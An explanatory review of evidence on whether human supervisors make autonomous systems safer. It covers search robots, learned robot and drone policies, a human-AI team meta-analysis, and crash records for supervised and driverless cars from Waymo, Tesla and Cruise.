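The teams found 11 percent more objects and covered 11 percent more ground than the robots alone. Operators helped most in difficult places. In one pair of missions, the robots alone got stuck at a narrow gap left by an added obstacle, while the operator got them through. In routine conditions the scores were comparable. On the last course, the teams and the autonomous robots covered the same amount of ground, and in one pair of missions the autonomous robots found all 16 objects four minutes sooner than the team.

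The operators achieved this while driving the robots by hand for only about two minutes per mission. For 70 percent of the time, the robots worked under "directed autonomy", in which they divided up the exploration themselves while the operator assigned tasks or marked areas as priorities. In an earlier experiment, *I call shotgun!*, more than 100 novices also searched best when the robot did the driving and they gave it occasional directions. However, that experiment compared two kinds of team with each other, not with a robot alone.

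### Five safety events

Robinson and colleagues had a safety pilot with an emergency stop button follow each robot in both conditions. They counted a safety event whenever a pilot stopped a robot to prevent damage or because it was trapped or had fallen. They also counted one fall in which nobody pressed the button. They excluded one stop in an autonomous mission, when a robot had walked into a staging area that should have been closed off.

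In the missions with an operator, one robot tried to climb a steep ramp and another fell into a ditch. In those without an operator, a robot got caught on equipment, another fell over in the same mission, and a third pulled on temporary fencing. Robinson and colleagues reported one such event per 563 minutes of robot time with an operator and one per 371 minutes without, a 34 percent lower rate for the teams. Each condition had only about 570 minutes of robot time, from six half-hour missions with three or four robots, so the true intervals must be about half as long, but the ratio between them is the same.

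The five safety events split three to two, which is as close to a tie as five events can come. If operators do cut the rate by a third, an experiment would need roughly 200 events to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the reduction. At the rate seen in these missions, that would take about 480 missions.

The interviews with the operators are more informative about how people prevent and cause accidents. One operator, watching the autonomous mission in which a robot fell, would have steered it away from the grass and thought this might have prevented the fall, which would have counted as a caught error. The other described an earlier cave run in which the operators lost confidence in the robots and spoiled their actions by taking over, which made robots roll over and damaged their hardware. After watching the autonomous missions, the operators said they would intervene less.

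Several features of the experiment limit how far these results apply. Novices might catch fewer errors and spoil more correct actions than these two experts. The autonomous mission always came second, so the operator already knew the course when confirming the finds. On the other hand, any wear on the robots would have put autonomy at a disadvantage. The safety pilots also took over part of the operator's job, and one operator admitted paying little attention to the robots' safety because other people were watching the robots.

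### How much the robots had learned

Robinson and colleagues mention machine learning only when discussing object recognition. *Passing Through Narrow Gaps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tidd, Cosgun and colleagues, 2021) reports that engineers wrote separate behaviours for the team's tracked robots to follow a path, get clear of an obstacle and level themselves when tilted, and ranked these behaviours by priority. The search missions are therefore evidence about supervising autonomous robots in general, not about supervising robots trained by reinforcement learning.

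Tidd and colleagues used reinforcement learning to get a robot through doorways only centimetres wider than itself, a situation in which operators often step in. One policy learned to squeeze through, sometimes by touching the door frame and turning against it. A second policy learned when to activate the first. In tests on a real robot, it got through 73 percent of the time when an operator activated the first policy and 40 percent when the second policy did. In simulation, the figures were 93 and 63 percent.

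An operator can improve a learned system considerably just by choosing when it uses a skill. Some of the difference may come from the approach to the door, since the second policy had trained starting from farther away and facing in any direction. Getting through the gap counted as success even if there was contact with the frame, so the experiment doesn't show which arrangement was safer.

### Drones guarding an airport

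*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) compares people, trained drones and a combination of the two. In the simulator, five drones protect an airport's restricted zone from an intruding drone. The defenders win if one gets within 10 metres of the intruder and disables it, and lose if the intruder reaches the zone. The radar has a 5 percent chance of missing the intruder each second, so the defenders have to anticipate its path.

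Eleven people, most of them with no drone experience, controlled all five defending drones by clicking waypoints on a map. They won 62 percent of rounds when the intruder followed a fixed set of waypoints and 64 percent when its route was random. Drones trained by reinforcement learning without human input won about 90 percent of rounds against the fixed route and about 80 percent against the random one.

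The participants then supervised trained drones in the version with random routes and redirected them when they saw a better move. Islam and colleagues used 500 winning rounds from this supervised play as examples for a new learner. The learner with examples won more than 80 percent of rounds after 1,000 training episodes, while a learner without examples needed at least 3,500 to reach 80 percent. The learner with examples also had about 10 percent better final performance. It did better, too, than learners given 500 winning rounds played entirely by people or entirely by trained drones, possibly because the supervised rounds covered more of the airspace.

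Islam and colleagues conclude that collaboration outperforms both people and AI alone, but nobody was supervising the new learner when it was scored. To support their conclusion, they would need to report the win rate of trained drones with a person redirecting them live. They report only how participants rated their own experience. Participants felt that they performed better and with less effort when correcting trained drones than when controlling all five themselves, but they always did the correcting second, after 30 to 40 rounds of practice.

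Like the robot studies of takeovers, the experiment is good evidence that a learner can improve from corrections. It doesn't show that a supervised learner does better than an unsupervised one. Live supervision might even have lowered the win rate, because the participants were worse at the task than the drones they were correcting.

### When the AI is better than the person

Vaccaro and colleagues found that this difference in ability matters a great deal. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, on tasks such as classifying images, detecting fake reviews and writing text. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare the results, the researchers used Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the AI alone scores 80, the team scores 77 and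 the standard deviation is 13, then $g$ is −0.23.

That happens to be the average that they found when comparing each team with the better of its two members.

| Comparison | Average $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
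| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the team did worse than its better member alone. Teams did better than either member alone when the person was the stronger one, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was stronger.

One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same procedure for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI's advice, which was still worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with advice, which was better than the AI alone.

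The error formula gives the minimum share of the AI's answers that participants must have corrected or made worse. With the birds, the error rate fell from 27 percent for the AI alone to 10 percent for the team, so participants must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors. With the hotel reviews, the error rate rose from 27 to 31 percent, so they must have changed at least 5 percent of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

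Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it gave its answer, made no significant difference to whether teams achieved synergy, but the kind of task did. Average synergy was negative when teams had to choose from a fixed set of options ($g = -0.27$). It was positive when they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image ($g = 0.19$), though this result could be due to chance.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that teams might do better if the AI handled only the parts of a task at which it is clearly superior. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance like this. The average effect in these three was +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the approach helps. Results across the 106 experiments also varied far more than chance would explain, so the overall average poorly predicts how any particular team will perform.

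### People who never find out whether they were right

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn how to use the AI. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback, and only three of those 10 examined how people's use of the AI changed during the session.

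Average synergy was slightly positive with feedback ($g = 0.12$) and slightly negative without it (−0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers: synergy was clearly negative without feedback (−0.31) and positive with it (0.30), although the range of plausible values for the positive figure still included zero. Explanations may help only if people can find out when the AI's reasoning leads to a wrong answer.

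Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative. No experiment gave feedback to only some of its participants, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The estimate for explanations with feedback also rests on only 24 of the 370 results. Their criticism of the experiments is stronger than their evidence for adding feedback. An average over a person's first 30 questions measures how people work with an AI that is new to them, and it may underestimate how well an experienced team performs.

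Supervisors of reliable machines find it harder to learn from feedback because they see few errors. If a machine errs once in a thousand actions, 30 consecutive actions have only a 3 percent chance of including an error. A supervisor who takes over also rarely finds out whether the takeover was necessary, because nobody sees what the machine would have done. In simulation, researchers can replay the same situation with and without the person, as Jiang and colleagues did with their tunnel robot. That is not possible on a real road or building site, where a needless takeover can look the same as one that saved a life.

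### From single questions to continuous control

In more than 95 percent of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision. A supervisor does different work, which could make the result better or worse.

A person who answers questions with an AI's help has to respond to every one, whereas a supervisor who does nothing approves the machine's action, even if they weren't paying attention. But a supervisor who doesn't interfere can't make the machine's results worse, while a person who has to give an answer may repeatedly overrule good advice. The AI in the hotel and bird experiment was also wrong on more than a quarter of its cases, so participants had many errors to find, unlike someone watching a machine that fails once a day.

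Most of these experiments also treat each question separately, whereas actions in continuous control affect what happens next. This can help the supervisor, who may notice a robot's wrong turn several seconds later and still bring it back. But it also means that a takeover puts the person in charge for a while, unlike in the meta-analysis, where people could overrule an answer without taking on any further work. Suppose a takeover lasts 100 steps, and the person's error rate in ordinary driving is 0.05 percentage points per step higher than the machine's. Each takeover then adds an average of 0.05 errors, so takeovers make the team safer only if more than one in twenty prevents an error by the machine.

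Accuracy also differs from safety. Accuracy in identifying birds counts every wrong answer equally, but a supervisor may reasonably accept a hundred needless stops to prevent one serious collision. A team with a negative $g$ for accuracy could therefore still be the safer choice.

The finding about relative ability probably does carry over if it refers to the moments when the person steps in. A supervisor doesn't have to drive better than the machine overall. Robinson and colleagues' operators improved the search mainly by getting robots through places where the robots were weak, and made little difference where the robots did well.

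### Recent tests of safety

Few studies of shared control from 2025 and 2026 measure safety and also run the machine by itself. More often, they compare an assisted operator with an unassisted one. In *An XR-Based System for Enhanced Spatial Awareness in Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (2026), remote drivers had 0.75 collisions per run with the basic system and 0.20 with the most protective set of aids. Adding touch feedback made them faster but raised collisions to 0.30, because they drove more aggressively. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) reports no collisions and a 97.3 percent success rate when people steered a simulated robot with its help, and compares this with unassisted steering and an older kind of assistance. These results show how assistance affects a person's performance, but not whether the robot needed a person.

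Assistance doesn't always make an operator safer, either. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) found that sharing control of a legged robot reduced the operator's effort, but its user study showed no statistically significant improvement in safety. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested several ways of helping a person operate a robot arm. In cluttered spaces, assistance without built-in safety limits tended to increase collisions. Adding the limits reduced collisions, but the arm had the fewest when the person steered with the limits alone, without assistance based on predictions of what the person wanted.

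*SAFe-Copilot* (2025) comes closer to comparing shared control with autonomy. In 40 simulated traffic scenarios, the system chooses between an autonomous driving system's plan and a human driver's plan, and a plan counts as correct if it completes the route without a collision. But the designers wrote the human plans and decided in advance which plans would be correct. The scenarios can therefore test whether the system picks the better plan, but not how often real drivers would get the car out of danger or put it in danger.

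In Li and colleagues' 2025 driving experiment, training was much safer with human takeovers than when the learner drove alone. But a learner makes many mistakes during training, which is when a supervisor helps most, according to the error formula. The comparison doesn't show whether the person would still have helped once the learner drove well.

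## What supervised and driverless cars show

Automated cars are the largest natural test of whether a supervisor makes a machine safer. Companies run them on ordinary streets both with a person at the wheel who can take over and with nobody at the wheel. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required these companies to report crashes. Waymo's cars had covered about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. But the companies choose which cars get a supervisor, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment.

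### Reinforcement learning in driving software

In published research on driving, reinforcement learning mainly supplements imitation of human drivers. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a Waymo paper, reports that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough to teach a policy to handle complex situations by copying. The researchers added altered examples in which the car collided or left the road, and penalized those events, but they did not have the policy learn by trial and error. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), also from Waymo, combined imitation with reinforcement learning using simple rewards. The resulting policy failed over 38 percent less often than one trained by imitation alone in the hardest test scenarios.

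In *CLEAR* (2026), a pretrained network proposes a path and a speed, and a second policy learns by reinforcement learning to correct them, much as Schaff and Walter's copilot learned to correct an operator's commands. These papers don't establish how much reinforcement learning goes into the cars now carrying passengers, so those cars' record on the road is evidence about supervising automated driving in general.

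### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who is in the car | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | An owner at the wheel | Must watch the road and be ready to take over |
| Safety driver | A trained employee at the wheel | Watches the road and can take over |
| Driverless with remote help | Passengers or nobody | Staff elsewhere advise the car or, at Tesla, sometimes drive it |
| Driverless without remote help | Passengers or nobody | Nobody can help with the driving |

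An owner and a safety driver do similar jobs, but the safety driver is trained and paid to watch. IIHS warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising driver assistance is monotonous and wears down people's attention, and that many owners trust the technology too much. Waymo, Tesla and Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in 2023, have all used remote staff, so their records don't cover cars without remote help.

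### What remote staff do

Waymo's remote staff cannot steer its cars. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) quotes a letter in which Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that the staff give guidance, which the car can accept or reject. In one exception, specially trained staff can make a stuck car creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said nobody had used this function outside training.

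Tesla's remote operators can drive the car. In July 2025, one took over a robotaxi that would not move forward and drove it over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. Another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026, and a third hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph that May. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted five such crashes by November. It found no remote driver at the controls in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox.

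Every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek points out, because interventions that went well don't produce crash reports. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate their crash rate. Operators also tend to take over when the car is already stuck. Remote driving is still a plausible source of new errors, since the operator depends on a mobile connection and can't feel the car move.

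### The insurance institute's study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The comparison was difficult mainly because companies had to report almost any contact, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation in use, 159 met or might have met that standard. Waymo cars had 89 of these, 64 of them while driverless.

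Over 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, excluding interstates and freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent overall, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside.

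Safety drivers were supervising in Waymo's other 25 crashes. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage data for supervised driving, so the smaller count doesn't show that supervision was safer. Supervised driving had a lower crash rate than driverless driving only if safety drivers covered more than 19.5 million miles in those years.

National counts have the same problem. Espeland (2026) reports in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* that cars without a safety driver accounted for 5 percent of automated cars' crashes in 2021 and 89 percent in the first half of 2025. Growth in driverless mileage could produce this rise even if driverless cars were becoming safer. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require monthly mileage reports for each location, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately.

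### San Francisco, where both mileages exist

California requires companies testing automated cars to report their mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) uses these reports to compare supervised and driverless cars in San Francisco.

| Who was driving | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Uber drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
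| Automated cars with safety drivers, 2020–2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Driverless Waymo cars, 2022–2023 | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Driverless Cruise cars, 2022–2023 | 0.73 million | 44 | 60.5 |

These rates are much higher than those in the IIHS study because they include minor crashes. Waymo's 14 crashes are consistent with a true rate of about 8 to 24 per million miles, so the table can't show whether its driverless cars were safer than the supervised ones.

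Cruise's driverless crash rate was nearly four times the supervised rate. Safety drivers may have prevented many of Cruise's crashes, but this comparison is not strong evidence that they did, because the supervised figure combines four companies and Cruise's own supervised rate could have been much higher than 15.7. The supervised miles also came mostly from earlier years, and the driverless cars drove more at night, when there was less traffic. Chen and Shladover conclude that the samples were too small to establish whether automated cars were safer than human drivers.

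### Waymo's own figures

Waymo reports that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over 271.3 million driverless miles than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. It also reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag deployed.

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it adjusts for the estimated 32 percent that people don't report. It doesn't adjust for unreported crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so human drivers probably look somewhat safer than they are.

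The choice of benchmark strongly affects the comparison in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who included Oakland and other surrounding areas and didn't adjust for unreported crashes, used 1.27. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90 percent below its benchmark and 47 percent below theirs. The rate is lower in both comparisons, but the size of the difference is less certain.

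Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent relative to people driving recent models with modern safety features.

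Critics question whether robotaxi trips and human-driven trips are comparable. Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human-driven one. Waymo acknowledges that its benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still do worse than a careful driver. Even a perfect human benchmark wouldn't show how a Waymo car with a safety driver compares with one without.

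### Tesla's records and claims

Tesla has used driver assistance, safety monitors and driverless cars. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) used NHTSA data to show that Tesla's monthly reports of crashes involving driver assistance rose from 135 in March 2026 to 236 in July. Four of the July crashes killed a total of seven people. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described further deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. The crash reports don't include total mileage, so they can't be used to calculate a crash rate. Tesla also withholds the software version and its description of each crash.

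Tesla says that its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving, has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead objects that Tesla's methods understate crashes and that crashes have grown faster than mileage. In the first nine months of 2026, Tesla reported 950 driver assistance crashes with airbag deployment, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. The Office of Senator Markey adds that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends Tesla its data. Even if Tesla's figure is right, it measures how the car and an owner perform together, so it doesn't show how the car would perform without the owner.

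Tesla's robotaxis started in Austin in June 2025 with human safety monitors on board. They had 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) later put their mileage at about 800,000, or one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla estimates that an average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. But robotaxi reports include very minor contacts, and Electrek found that other drivers had caused most of the crashes.

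Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. By Motorhead's count, the driverless cars had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles from then through the end of September. That is about 12 per million miles, compared with about 17.5 in the earlier period with monitors. A difference this size could easily be due to chance, and the software may have improved in the meantime, so the lower rate doesn't show that removing the monitors made the cars safer.

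On July 22, Tesla claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). NHTSA's data list three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so whether the claim is true depends on what counts as notable. There were 15 more crashes in August and September, including one that put someone in hospital. Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than mileage. But if both mileage figures are right, the cars drove about 1.6 million miles after Tesla's announcement, and their crash rate fell.

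### Crashes that safety drivers prevented

When a safety driver prevents a crash, there is usually nothing to report, so crash records leave out the main benefit of supervision. Waymo tried to measure this benefit by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019, along with 65,000 driverless miles.

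For each takeover, Waymo simulated what the same version of the driving software would have done from the moment the person took control. If the simulated car's path crossed someone else's, a model of human reactions estimated whether the other person would have braked or swerved in time. Most takeovers had nothing to do with safety, and more than 99.9 percent would have led to no contact if the software had kept driving.

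The simulation still showed 27 contacts that safety drivers had avoided. The supervised cars had 19 real contacts, ranging from a pedestrian walking into a stationary car to serious collisions. Without safety drivers, there would have been about 46 contacts, so the drivers prevented roughly 59 percent. They also prevented five of the seven crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag. Other road users made errors in nearly all of these events, so a safety driver can prevent crashes that aren't the machine's fault.

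This is the most direct evidence that supervision makes automated cars safer, but it comes from Waymo's own simulations of its 2019 software. The reaction model gives only one response to each situation, whereas real people's responses vary. Takeovers may also have caused some of the 19 real contacts, in which case the cars alone would have had fewer than 46 contacts. The study estimates the errors people caught but not the correct actions they spoiled, which the error formula also includes.

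Crash reports give conflicting hints about whether safety drivers prevent collisions or cause them. Among the police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, the automated car struck someone else in 4 of 53 cases with a driver aboard and in 17 of 105 driverless cases. Safety drivers may have prevented some collisions that the automated system would have caused, though the difference could be due to chance. But in Espeland's data on sideswipes between cars going the same way, the automated car struck the other in 8 of 24 cases after a safety driver had deliberately taken over, compared with 8 of 242 driverless cases. Some drivers may have swerved into another car, or they may have taken over when a collision was already unavoidable. Both explanations are plausible because takeovers take seconds.

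### Harder roads and rare crashes

Companies tend to use safety drivers where their cars are least ready. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company starts in a new area with people driving, then lets the car drive itself with a safety driver, and removes the safety driver only after judging the car ready. Supervised miles therefore include more driving on unfamiliar streets and with less-tested software than driverless miles do.

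This can make a helpful supervisor look harmful. Suppose driverless cars have one crash per million miles in a familiar city and four in a new one, and a safety driver halves both rates. A company that drives 10 million driverless miles in the familiar city can expect 10 crashes. If it also drives 10 million supervised miles, 9 million of them in the new city and the rest in the familiar one, it can expect 18.5 crashes. The supervised rate is 85 percent higher, although the safety drivers prevent half of the crashes in both cities.

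Tesla's Cybercab shows how testing can distort a crash record. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the car, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, entered commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) gives a total of eight crashes in two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h. The two crashes with injuries happened during higher-speed trials with a test driver aboard. The higher speed more likely caused the injuries than the driver's presence did.

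Severe crashes are also too rare for most comparisons. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. At the human rate in their data, only 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected over that distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. Waymo's later record contains about one serious-injury crash per 90 million miles. If safety drivers halved that rate, supervised and driverless cars would each need to drive more than 4 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

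### A comparison that would isolate the supervisor

To measure the supervisor's effect, a company would have to assign safety drivers to trips at random. Trips with and without a safety driver would use the same cars, software and remote help on the same streets at the same hours. Researchers would count crashes by the same standard in both groups and include any crash after a takeover in the supervised group's total. They could use simulations like Waymo's to estimate how many crashes the takeovers prevented and how many they caused. A second trial could randomly vary what remote staff are allowed to do.

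Such a trial would be acceptable only if the car were already safe enough to drive without anyone at the wheel. It therefore couldn't measure how much safety drivers help while the software is still new, which is probably when they prevent the most crashes.

The mileage needed depends on the size of the effect. If safety drivers halved police-reportable crashes, each group would need about 38 million miles for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, assuming Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. But if safety drivers prevented only a sixth of these crashes, each group would need roughly 400 million miles, more than Waymo's driverless cars have covered in total.
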